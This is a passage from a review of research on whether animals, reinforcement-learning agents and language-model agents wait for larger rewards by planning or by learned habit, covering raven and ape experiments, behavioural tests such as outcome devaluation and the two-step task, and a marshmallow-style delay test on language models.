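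The simulated raven chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. A behaviour worth 5 is therefore about twenty times as likely as one worth 2, and the raven usually leaves the small food alone. Without *w*, taking the stone leads only to an apparatus with no value of its own, so the value of taking the stone shrinks towards zero. When Lind ran this version, the raven increasingly took the small reward.

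The raven's choice before the delay can rely on value that the object gained when food followed promptly, so that value doesn't have to pass back across the delay. Each minute of delay in the simulation is a step in which the animal meets only a background stimulus, and its stored values don't fade. After the delay, the raven can pick up its object again and use it. Lind counts this as one reward for every two correct choices, compared with one for every correct choice when there is no delay. A 17-hour delay therefore makes the task little harder for this learner, even though choosing correctly across it looks like impressive foresight.

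With 500 simulated animals per experiment, the model reproduced several patterns in the data. The ravens did better than the apes, probably because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. The apes improved over their first two experiments and got worse when the tool changed from a tube to a hook. The ravens did worse when the small food appeared alongside a delay, and were almost perfect once the delay was removed. However, the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and their temporary decline with the bottle cap was less steep.

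Mulcahy and Call designed their last experiment to test whether conditioning could explain their results. New apes that returned with the hook got food without having to use the tool. Mulcahy and Call argued that if these apes did worse than those in the other experiments, conditioning was an unlikely explanation. The apes brought the right tool on only 2 of 16 occasions, fewer than the simulation predicted. Lind replies that the link between tool and food was unclear and that two of the four apes never attempted the problem. He adds that penalising unrewarded behaviour more heavily would bring the model closer to the data. That adjustment is weak support because it comes after the fact, so this experiment remains the poorest fit, although it involved very few animals.

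The dispute is also about definitions. In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as choosing for a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition even though it cannot simulate outcomes. The model chooses each action from the current stimulus and stored values, so its choices are reflexes in the sense used here. Lind concludes only that associative learning could account for both studies. He had to guess the animals' starting values, how much the ravens preferred the larger food, and how much they had learned about the useless objects, so the simulations can't establish how the animals made their choices.

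### When associative learning produces self-control

In *A-learning*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) develop the same pair of equations into a general theory of animal learning. They show that it covers long chains of behaviour, the avoidance of punishment and some of the changes in behaviour that occur when an outcome loses its value. In the theory, animals store only values, not links between a behaviour and the particular outcome it brings. The theory also reproduces the well-known oddity that a response rewarded only some of the time takes longer to disappear once the rewards stop. A habit of waiting that was rewarded irregularly might therefore persist long after it stopped being useful.

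Lind writes that animals can acquire self-control through this kind of learning if they have enough information and experience. Waiting can itself be a behaviour with a value, as when a cat learns to hold still while its prey is far away. In the equations, experience matters because *w* settles over many trials at the average value of whatever tends to follow the stimulus, and that average depends on how the animal behaves.

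Suppose an animal has already waited for a while and can now either take food worth 2 or hold out for food worth 6. If it holds out one time in ten, its current situation is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. If it holds out nine times in ten, its situation is worth 5.6. Suppose there was also a one-in-five chance of losing everything during the first part of the wait. For the impatient animal, starting to wait is worth 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, which is less than the 2 it could take immediately, so it should not wait. For the patient animal, starting to wait is worth 4.48, so it should. Two animals with the same learning rule and environment could therefore settle into opposite habits, depending on what they did early on. Q-learning is less prone to this because it values each state by its best action, but it must still find the larger reward first.

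### Games that punish haste

Deep neural networks can fail to learn to wait for similar reasons. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with A2C, a standard model-free method, on games designed to mislead it. In one game, Flower, seeds are worth nothing at first but grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. When the agent picks one, another begins to grow as soon as the agent moves away. The best strategy is to let each flower mature before picking it.

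Early in training, the agent was slow to find the flowers, which gave them time to grow, and its score rose as it learned where they were. It then found a circuit through all of them and ran it faster and faster, so it picked them too young and its score fell. To recover, it would have had to give up points it was already earning, and it never did.

Bontrager and colleagues also ran six planning programs that could predict the effects of their actions with an exact simulator but had only 40 milliseconds per move. Five of the six beat A2C's average of 229 points, and the best scored 605. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planners did well merely because they were bad at collecting flowers, like the untrained network, so the scores may not show that patience requires planning.

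In another of the games, Invest, agents trained with the same method did learn to wait. The agent can hand points to one of three bankers and receive more later. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. All five trained agents invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner, and came back when the payment arrived, though the corner varied between training runs. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the superstitious rituals of pigeons fed by a timer, since the agent could have reinvested sooner by standing next to the banker.

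But the walk took about as long as the payment did, so it could also have worked as a clock. In the last section, an agent on a grid similarly used its own moves in place of thoughts. The Invest agent averaged 70 points, compared with 190 for the best planner and less than 18 for the other five. It ignored the red banker, whose return was larger but took twice as long. A2C had no component for waiting in either game, so that can't explain why it waited in only one. The rewards it found during training are a more likely explanation.

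### An accumulator with a threshold

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) made a stronger case for a built-in component. In its mode-estimation task, the environment picks a hidden digit from 0 to 9. At each step, it shows the agent that digit with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of the other nine at random. The agent can guess the hidden digit or wait for another sample, so this is a case of information waiting. A correct guess earns 30 points on the first step and 1 point less for each step the agent waits. The agent loses 30 points if it guesses wrong or fails to guess within 30 steps.

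Their accumulator replaces the network's usual output. It has one running total for each possible guess and adds the new evidence to these totals at every step. It then converts the totals into preferences that sum to 1:

$$\rho_i = \frac{e^{\nu_i}}{\sum_j e^{\nu_j}}$$

Here ν*ᵢ* is the total for guess *i*. The agent guesses only when one preference exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise waits. Suppose each digit shown adds 1 to its own total and τ is 0.8. After three 6s and one 2, the preference for 6 is about 0.65, so the agent waits. If it then sees another 6, the preference rises to about 0.84 and the agent guesses. The designers built in the threshold as a gate, an idea from theories of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures in which some pathways promote an action while others hold it back.

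Agarwal and colleagues compared the accumulator with a recurrent network that could choose a no-op. In one version, the agent learned only the threshold, and in another it also learned how to turn its observations into evidence. They estimated the best possible score for an accumulator by simulation. The last row below, added for this report, gives the expected score under the reward rule of a pure reflex that guesses the first digit it sees.

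| Average reward at noise level ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accumulator | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Learned threshold and evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Recurrent network with no-op | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Guess the first digit | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network could not learn to wait when the observations were noisy. They think this is because the network must respond to a digit with the no-op many times and then, when the same digit appears again, suddenly respond with a guess. It can distinguish these occasions only by using its memory, and they argue that such abrupt changes are hard for neural networks to learn.

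The scores suggest a more basic problem than haste. At ε = 0.2, the network did much better than the reflex, so it must have learned to wait for some further samples. At ε = 0.6 and 0.8, it did worse than the reflex, which doesn't wait at all. Its score of −23 at ε = 0.6 is close to the −24 that an agent would get by guessing blindly on the first step. At ε = 0.8, it scored −30. Even blind guesses are right about one time in ten, so an agent can average −30 only if it almost never guesses before the deadline. The network therefore seems to have waited too long at the highest noise level.

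The training conditions also differed. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded the agents for random behaviour, a common way to encourage exploration. This reward had a weight of 5 for the recurrent network, 0.5 for the agent that learned only the threshold, and 1 and 2 for the two parts of the other accumulator agent. The threshold-only agent also received its observations in a simpler code. The experiment shows that an accumulator makes this task easier to learn, but not that a recurrent network can't learn it. Later work also counts against the general claim that agents need a built-in component for waiting, because a recurrent network trained on Sokoban learned to stall before pushing boxes without one.

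### A choice between reacting and planning

Some recent agents have both a fast policy and a planner, and must learn which to use. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) study this choice in *When to Plan*. Their agent's reactive policy consists of four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks. The planner uses A\* search and has a perfect model of the environment. Both are in place before the main training starts. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to learn a meta-policy that chooses, at each decision, a single reactive step or a short, medium or long plan.

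A reactive step takes one unit of time. A plan of *k* steps takes *k* units to carry out and another 0.5*k* to compute, so a ten-step plan takes 15 units. That plan saves time if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to make the same progress. The meta-policy receives the distance to the goal, its previous choice, and a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, along with a short history of all three, but doesn't observe the environment directly. In most of the environments, the uncertainty measure is how much the four networks disagree or how evenly their combined vote is spread over the possible actions.

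The agent that learned which strategy to use beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. In a version of Sokoban, it needed 24.3 units of time on average, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy (always making medium plans) and 133.0 for always reacting. With a robot arm, it needed 12.2 units, compared with 30.0 for always making long plans. The advantage was small in a task with a key and a locked door, at 25.1 units compared with 27.2.

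Labiosa and Hanna then removed the meta-policy's inputs one at a time. Average cost across the environments rose from 24.1 to 43.5 without the history, and to 36.8 without the uncertainty measure. Removing either of the other two inputs had little effect on average, and the Sokoban agent did slightly better without the distance to the goal. When the cost of planning rose, the agent planned less often but hardly changed its mix of short, medium and long plans, so it had learned less about how far ahead to plan than about when to plan.

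In a further experiment on three of the environments, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's moves while the meta-policy trained. As they improved, the meta-policy called the planner less and less, until it always reacted. Thinking declined in the same way in the ten-state example. By the end, the agent still had a working planner and a gate that could call it, but its behaviour on these tasks would not have revealed either.

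These results show that an agent can learn to operate a gate and that doing so saves time. They don't show whether training would have created the gate, since Labiosa and Hanna compared the meta-policy only with fixed uses of the same planner and reactive policy. A more direct test would train a single recurrent network under the same time pressure and check whether it learned to divide its own computation in this way.

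### Learning how long to wait

In *Learning When to Act*, Di Gioia (2026) lets an agent choose how long to wait, from 10 to 300 seconds. The interval is a weighted sum of a few inputs, including the task's urgency, the agent's fatigue and how widely its predicted futures diverge. The agent adjusts the weights after each action. The reward accounts for the interval's length, because a simpler reward would teach an overloaded agent to act more often. The weights start at sensible values, so that urgency and uncertainty shorten the wait and fatigue lengthens it.

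The main measure is efficiency, defined as successes per second of waiting. Over five random seeds, the learning agent scored 0.0162, which was 22.8 percent higher than the 0.0132 scored by a fixed 60-second interval. In separate ablations, the full agent scored 0.0290. Freezing the weights reduced this to 0.0131, and removing the measure of diverging futures reduced it to 0.0214.

These gains provide little evidence about patience. Success in the simulated environment depends on whether the agent happens to be overloaded and how urgent the task is, not on how long the agent waits. About 79 percent of actions succeed, and dividing 0.79 by the fixed interval of 60 seconds gives that policy's score of 0.0132. By the same calculation, an agent that always waited the minimum of 10 seconds would score about 0.079, far more than the full agent. The measure therefore rewards acting as often as possible.

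The agent also shows little sign of having learned its response to urgency. It waited 41.5 seconds in very urgent situations and 59.5 seconds in idle ones, but the starting weight for urgency would produce exactly this 18-second difference on its own. A better test would use an environment where acting too early does harm.

### Planning as a stage in a language model's reasoning

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*. Their system, SR²AM, answers mathematical and scientific questions, analyses data and searches the web. At each turn, a stage called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act directly. To make a new plan, the model writes down the current situation, a series of actions and the state it expects after each one. The same model writes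 both the configurator's decision and the plan in its chain of thought.

The larger version, with 30 billion parameters, first learned this structure from 10,787 worked examples, which taught it to make an explicit decision about planning. Deng and colleagues built the examples from reasoning traces collected from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They had a language model mark the steps in each trace that needed planning and write out the plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the larger version mainly for correct answers, with a smaller reward for keeping to the required format, which discouraged it from dropping the structure.

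During reinforcement learning, plans grew to extend 22.8 percent further ahead on average, while the frequency of planning rose by only 2.0 percentage points. Training did not directly reward planning further ahead, so it seems to have helped the model. Deng and colleagues report that the larger version used 25.8 to 95.3 percent fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size. Those models had different training histories, however, so the difference can't be attributed to the configurator alone.

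The configurator also isn't a distinct controller in the sense used here, because the same weights produce its decisions and everything else the model writes. An experimenter therefore has no separate part to remove. The configurator does have a definite place in the text, and it governs planning across several kinds of task. An experimenter could delete or rewrite its decision in the text and see what the model does next. This would test whether the written decision affects the model's behavior, but it wouldn't locate the mechanism that produces the decision.

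### A gate that needs a long enough memory

*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (Lago, 2026) claims that a mechanism for choosing between two kinds of control forms during training. Reactive control responds to the latest feedback, while prospective control relies on predicted results of movement. In the paper's simple model of how infants learn to move, an agent uses a simulated arm it can't see to steer a cursor along a horizontal line to a goal. A setting called task demand, *d*, ranges from 0 to 1. Raising it moves the goal closer and requires the agent to stop more precisely.

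A gate reads the last *k* steps and produces a confidence between 0 and 1, where a higher value favours prospective control:

$$c_t = \sigma\left(w^{\top} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \alpha_i W_V z_{t-i}\right)$$

In this formula, $z_{t-i}$ describes the cursor and goal *i* steps ago, *w* and $W_V$ are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and determine how much each past step counts. The gate computes them by comparing the current action and task demand with those of each earlier step. Lago measures how well the gate separates easy tasks from hard ones by subtracting its confidence at *d* = 0.88 from its confidence at *d* = 0.

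| Steps the gate can see (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in confidence | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.192 | about 0.198 |

With a window of four steps or fewer, the gate behaved almost the same way on all tasks. A difference appeared at eight steps and levelled off after 32. Lago had predicted a threshold near ten steps, the length of a full prospective movement. According to the paper's conclusion, the pattern is fully resolved from eight steps, but the difference measured there is less than a quarter of its final size, so the change looks more gradual.

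The ablations suggest that window size matters more than gate depth. With a 32-step window, one layer of attention gave a difference of 0.164, two layers gave 0.192 and three gave 0.195. Lago also replaced the gate with a fixed moving average over past steps. The average reproduced the growth of the gate's confidence over time but stayed at 0.50 whatever the task demand, so smoothing the past was not enough to choose between the two modes.

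The gate's architecture accounts for part of the threshold. With a window of one step, the only attention weight must be 1, so the stated task demand can't change the output through that weight. The training schedule also matters, because the gate receives no updates in the first phase and stays at a confidence of 0.5. It starts to commit when updates begin in the second phase. Lago compares this to the sudden transitions seen when language models learn new abilities, but here the experimenter chose when the change could begin.

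More importantly, the gate was part of the design, and Lago trained it to match a preset probability of prospective control for each level of demand. An oracle supplied the actions during training, so the gate never learned from the consequences of its own choices. The experiment does show how much recent history such a gate needs to reproduce a given rule. To test whether the rule emerges without being preset, one would have to reward the agent only for reaching the goal and see whether the gate still favoured prospective control on the easy tasks.

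## Behavioural tests that separate planning from habit

The waiting-table agent is slow to stop waiting when the later reward disappears, because it stores a value for waiting but no record of what waiting leads to. Psychologists look for this slowness to find out whether an animal is acting from habit, and researchers can test artificial agents in a similar way.

### Outcome devaluation

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the traditional test, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness in a different setting. Finally, the animal can press both levers again, but neither delivers food.

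An animal that predicts the outcome of each press should now prefer the lever whose food it still likes. An animal that relies on stored values should press both levers as before, since pressing has never led to anything bad. The levers deliver no food during the test, because the first unpleasant pellet would start to correct the stored value. Using two levers helps because illness or missing food could make an animal press less in general, but wouldn't explain why it avoids one lever in particular.

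Animals tend to pass this test early in training and can fail it after long practice, which many researchers interpret as a shift from model-based to model-free control. Artificial agents often practise far longer than laboratory animals, and several agents in the earlier sections deliberated less as their immediate responses improved. An agent might therefore pass the test halfway through training and fail it at the end.

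### Devaluing a reward worth waiting for

The same procedure can test an agent that waits. Suppose an agent learns a task in which it can take 1 point now or wait ten steps for 2, sometimes under a red light and sometimes under a blue one. After training, the experimenter places it several times at the end of the red wait, where it now receives nothing. The experimenter then starts the agent from the beginning under each light and records its first choice, before it can learn from waiting again.

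With a discount factor of 0.95, the table agent's entry for collecting the red reward has fallen from 2 to 0, but its entry for waiting at the start is still 1.20, so it waits under both lights. An agent that predicts consequences now values waiting under the red light at 0 and takes the 1 point instead, but it still waits under the blue light. An agent that stopped waiting under both lights might only have become less patient.

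A neural network is harder to test than a table because the same weights produce its responses in many situations. If the experimenter keeps training it at the end of the red wait, the updates may also lower the value of waiting at the start, because both inputs contain a red light. The network would then pass the test without predicting anything. Freezing the weights avoids this problem, but the network then needs a memory to carry information about the change from one situation to the next. If later rewards often failed during training, the network may also have learned to respond to an empty delivery by taking the 1 point next time. The test is more convincing if the agent never met that kind of change in training.

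Of the four rival explanations, cached waiting predicts that the agent will wait under both lights. An agent with a learned plan and no gate should take the 1 point under the red light and wait under the blue one. A gate produced by training would let the agent act at once under the red light if it responds to predicted reward, but would keep the agent waiting if it responds to elapsed time. A built-in controller that uses its own model of the world should respond to the change, but an accumulator like the one Agarwal and colleagues built would keep collecting the same amount of evidence, because training has fixed its threshold.

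### Changing where waiting leads

An experimenter can also keep the reward the same and change the route to it. Suppose the 2 points are still there, but waiting at the fifth step now ends the task with no points. The experimenter places the agent at the fifth step, lets it discover this, and then returns it to the start. A planner can combine this discovery with what it has already learned and take the 1 point immediately. The table agent still has a value of 1.20 stored for waiting at the start, so it waits.

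Comparing the two kinds of change helps to identify an intermediate case, the successor representation. An agent of this kind stores how often it expects to visit each later state, with later visits discounted, and it stores the reward of each state separately. It then calculates the value of a state *s* as

$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

where *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to *s*′ after starting in *s*. For an agent that has learned to wait, the entry from the start to the end of the delay is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Multiplying this by the reward of 2 gives the familiar 1.20.

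If the reward falls to 0, the value of waiting also falls to 0, so the agent passes the devaluation test without simulating the ten steps. But if the route changes at the fifth step, the stored 0.60 stays the same until the agent has travelled the new route from the start. Until then, it keeps waiting for a reward it can no longer reach. Akam and colleagues cite the successor representation as a way to approximate planning with less computation, and as one reason to treat model-free and model-based control as the ends of a spectrum.

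### The two-step task

Devaluation gives few informative choices, because the subject soon learns from the test itself. The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, can give many more. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a space-travel version. The player first chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet on 70 percent of trips and to the other planet on 30 percent. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, which may give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the player has to keep learning.

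To simplify, suppose each planet has only one alien. Ship A goes to planet X with probability 0.7 and to planet Y with probability 0.3, and ship B does the reverse. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player takes A, lands on Y by the rare route and gets a reward of 1.

A model-free learner credits the action it took. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, while B stays at 0.5, so the learner takes A again. A model-based learner credits the planet, so the value of Y rises to 0.75 and X stays at 0.5. It then works out what each ship is worth:

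$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

It switches to B, the ship that usually goes to the planet where it found the reward. The same calculation gives the values after each possible result of taking A:

| Result of taking A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Model-based values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
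| X, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| X, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Y, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Y, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

The two learners disagree only after a rare transition. Researchers therefore measure the stay probability, or how often a subject repeats its first choice after each of the four results. The task could also test deferral if A meant acting at once and B meant waiting. If a planner acted at once, reached Y by chance and found a reward there, it should wait on the next trial.

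People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. Kool and colleagues report that the model-based part almost vanished when participants also had to remember numbers. It also weakened when experimenters used magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area at the front of the brain. These results suggest that planning draws on resources that habit doesn't need, but getting them required experimenters to interfere with participants, not just observe their choices.

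The original task also gives subjects little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based agent won a reward on 55.7 percent of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choices. If a trained agent showed no sign of planning on this task, that would be weak evidence that it couldn't learn to plan. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version, in which the common route has a probability of 0.8 and each planet offers only one action. One planet gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9 percent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 percent.

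### The model-based pattern from model-free training

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues (2018) trained a 48-unit recurrent network on the two-step task. They trained it with A2C, the model-free method also used for the agents that picked flowers too early. At each step, the network received its current observation, its last action and its last reward. After training, they froze its weights and tested it.

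With its weights frozen, the network could still adapt by using its memory of earlier trials. On a simpler task with two levers that gave rewards at unknown rates, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one. Slow training had produced a network that could learn quickly by itself, an effect known as meta-reinforcement learning.

On the two-step task, the frozen network showed the model-based pattern of stay probabilities in all eight training runs. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also examined its prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual reward. In one trained network, these closely followed the errors of a model-based algorithm (*r*² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free one. The researchers suggest that model-free learning in the brain could similarly train the prefrontal cortex to carry out model-based learning.

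*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from the same group, includes an experiment closer to information waiting. The network played a five-turn game with eleven levers. One lever paid 5 points, nine paid 1 point, and the last paid at most 1 point but revealed which lever was worth 5. On the first turn, pulling the revealing lever earned 0.55 points on average, compared with 1.4 for picking one of the other ten at random. The trained network still pulled the revealing lever first, then pulled the 5-point lever for the remaining turns.

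A fixed rule would produce the same apparently deliberate sacrifice, because the revealing lever stayed in the same place and its payment always identified the best lever in the same way. The network could have stored one response for the first turn and one for each possible payment. The game shows that model-free training can teach an agent to give up reward for information, but it does not show that the agent compares the future consequences of doing so.

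### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues had already found two ways the two-step task can mislead researchers. In one, the analysis of their reduced task made even an ordinary model-free agent appear to take the transitions into account, although its values depended only on its own actions and rewards.

Suppose X is currently the better planet, so A is the correct choice. The probability of reaching a reward by the common route is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after a correct choice and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after an incorrect one. The corresponding probabilities for the rare route are 0.04 and 0.16. Trials that end in a reward by the common route therefore contain an unusually large share of correct choices. The agent tends to choose correctly when it already strongly prefers the better ship, and this preference also makes it likely to repeat the choice. Its preference before the trial thus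 produces an apparent response to the transition.

If the analysis includes a separate term for the tendency to repeat correct choices, the model-free agent no longer seems to respond to transitions. The model-based agent still does, though the estimated effect is about a third smaller.

The correction does not solve the other problem, which is that an agent can learn a rule linking the last result directly to the next choice, such as taking A after a reward on X and B after a reward on Y. Akam and colleagues call this the reward-as-cue strategy. It reproduces the model-based column of the table without predicting where either ship will go. Researchers can detect it by testing whether earlier trials affect the choice, because this strategy uses only the most recent trial, whereas a model-based learner's values also reflect earlier ones.

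The latent-state agent overcomes that limitation with a more elaborate habit. It assumes that one planet is rich and the other poor, and estimates which is which. If it starts undecided, one reward on Y raises the probability that Y is rich to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94, ignoring the small chance that the planets have swapped. It then applies a stored rule to take B if Y is probably rich. In the simulations, this agent earned about as much as the model-based one and responded to earlier trials in much the same way.

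The latent-state agent infers something it can't see, so it does more than react to its latest observation. But it doesn't predict what its action will lead to, so its choice is a cached response to the situation it infers. An agent could learn to wait in a similar way. If later rewards were available only some of the time during training, it could infer whether they were currently available and apply a stored rule to wait when they were. It would stop waiting soon after a reward failed to arrive, even though it had never compared the consequences of waiting and acting.

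Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the human results, because the habits take long experience to learn, while people usually play only about 200 trials and know how the task works before they start. Trained networks do get long experience; in two other simulations in the 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network for about 15,000 and 40,000 episodes.

### What the recurrent networks had learned

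*Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledged that its two-step result was open to other interpretations. The 2018 paper went further by examining the influence of trials up to five back, which can rule out reward-as-cue but not the latent-state strategy. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained their own recurrent networks and fitted several strategies to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state strategies fitted best overall, but only the latent-state strategy predicted choice probabilities consistent with the networks' own on individual trials. Further training brought the networks' activity closer to that strategy.

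Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, compare the strategies in more detail. They express an agent's preference as the log-odds of choosing A. For each trial, they plot this preference against its change after the result. Agents with similar stay probabilities can produce different plots.

For example, suppose a model-based learner values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5. A reward on X raises X's value by only 0.05, because that value was already high, while finding nothing on Y lowers Y's value by 0.25 and so shifts the learner's preference five times as far. For a latent-state agent in the reduced task, the two results are equally strong evidence that X is the rich planet, since each is four times as likely if it is than if it isn't.

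Ji-An and colleagues trained a recurrent network by meta-reinforcement learning and found that its plot resembled that of a latent-state agent, not a model-based one. The match was imperfect because the network's response to a result also depended on details of its earlier history. Before training settled, its activity did not resemble any of the strategies they considered. They analysed their own network, not the one from 2018, but their result greatly weakens the case for treating the model-based pattern as evidence of looking ahead.

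*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives a general reason to expect this result. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, meta-reinforcement learning approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best use of what the agent can infer about its task. As long as the ships keep their usual routes, an agent only needs to infer which planet is rich, so training gives no advantage to a network that also predicts each journey.

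Akam and colleagues suggest making such habits harder to learn by occasionally reversing the routes, so that A usually goes to Y and B to X. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes such a task. A reward on Y no longer determines the next choice by itself, because the subject also needs to know which ship currently goes there. A model-based learner can update its estimate of the routes and plan as before.

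Even with reversals, a large network with enough training could cache a response for each situation, because there are only four combinations of rich planet and current routes to recognise. An experimenter could avoid this by leaving reversals out of training, but a network might then fail the test because it can't learn new routes with its weights frozen, even if it plans with the old ones. The test is therefore most useful when the agent has been trained to update its knowledge but the particular combination in the test wasn't included in its training.

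### One network or two

These tests can rule out simple caching. Suppose an agent learns that a reward has been devalued, in a way that training hadn't linked to the choice to wait. If it stops waiting at its first opportunity, it can't be relying only on a stored value for waiting. If it also adapts at once to a new route, it is unlikely to be using a successor representation. Neither result shows whether a separate component controls the waiting.

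In the two-step task, Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network produced the model-based pattern with a single set of fully connected units. Moskovitz and colleagues obtained the same pattern from an agent with two networks, a simpler one and one that could override it, in a version of the task that signalled when the routes reversed. Under some training settings, the overriding network followed the model-based pattern and the simpler network followed the model-free one. Since the overriding network determined the agent's actions, an observer would have seen only the model-based pattern.

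A mixed pattern is equally ambiguous. The same two-network agent showed a mixture like that of many human subjects across a wide range of other settings, without a clean division into a planner and a habit. Moskovitz and colleagues identified the division of labour by examining each network and removing the overriding one, which shifted the agent's behaviour away from the model-based pattern.

In another test, called contingency degradation, the agent at first received a reward only if it acted, and later received rewards whatever it did. The longer the first phase lasted, the more slowly the agent gave up the action. The equivalent in the waiting task would be to deliver the 2 points even if the agent had already taken the 1. Slow adjustment would suggest a habit, but a single network could also adjust slowly. In the two-network agent, the simpler network was partly responsible for the slow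 adjustment, because removing it made the agent more flexible after long training.

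## Delayed-reward and abstention tests on language-model agents

Language models are harder to test for planned waiting because they have probably read about the test. The marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues also keeps its rewards fixed, so it can't show whether an agent would stop waiting if the second marshmallow disappeared. It does show when agents give in and which instructions make them do so.

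### Twenty chances to give in

Bogdanov and colleagues ran eight language models released in 2024 or 2025 through 84,540 episodes. Several, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, were small even for that time. The prompt gave each agent an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). The agent either saw what other agents were doing or was alone. It also had a tool for asking itself questions, which was either required or optional. These variations made 64 conditions for each model (4 × 4 × 2 × 2).

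Overall, 82.4 percent of agents waited through all twenty steps and earned the 2 points, and 17.6 percent claimed the 1 point early. (The 14,025 early claims are only 16.6 percent of the runs, so the published rate is probably an average over conditions of unequal size.)

To study timing, the researchers used two measures from medical statistics. A survival curve *S*(*t*) gives the share of agents still waiting after step *t*. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the share that claim at step *t* among those that have waited until then, so

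$$S(t) = S(t-1)\,\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

The paper reports an "initial eat rate" of 6.2 percent, which it does not formally define but describes as the share of agents that eat at minute 1. The other 93.8 percent have not eaten by then, and 82.4 percent of all agents still have not eaten at the end. If the hazard *h* were constant over the other 19 steps, then 0.938 × (1 − *h*)¹⁹ = 0.824, and *h* would be about 0.7 percent a step. The hazard at the start is therefore about nine times its later average.

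The later claims were probably spread unevenly. The paper reports a median time to claim of about 17 minutes among agents that claimed, but this conflicts with its other figures. Agents gave impulse as their reason in 42.6 percent of claims in steps 0 to 5, 16.0 percent in steps 14 to 19, and 37.4 percent overall. Unless impulse was more common in the middle steps than in the first six, at most about a fifth of the claims came in the last six steps.

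### One process or two kinds of agent

A mixture of agents whose patience never changes can produce a high hazard followed by a low one, the same curve that a quick impulse and then a slow wearing down would produce. Suppose one agent in ten claims with probability 0.5 at every step, and the other nine claim with probability 0.005. About 5.5 percent claim at the first step. The hasty agents soon drop out, so the hazard falls to about 0.7 percent by the sixth step, and about 81 percent of all agents wait to the end. These numbers are close to the real ones.

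The personas could well supply such a mixture. At any given step, a child's odds of claiming were 8.65 times an adult's, and a senior's were 5.60 times an adult's. If an adult had a 0.7 percent chance of claiming at a given step, an otherwise identical child would have a chance of about 5.7 percent. The odds of claiming were about a quarter as high for agents with no stated attitude to sweets as for agents that craved them. When the experimenters removed both kinds of persona, the early spike disappeared and nearly every agent waited to the end.

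Most early claims of the reward therefore seem to come from the assigned personas. An agent playing a child who craves sweets may claim the reward early because such a child would, which would be accurate role-play rather than a failure of restraint. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that the personas may simply set different objectives. The agents also don't eat anything, so there is no evidence that the patient ones had to overcome an appetite. Without a persona, a cached "I wait" response would be enough to produce the waiting.

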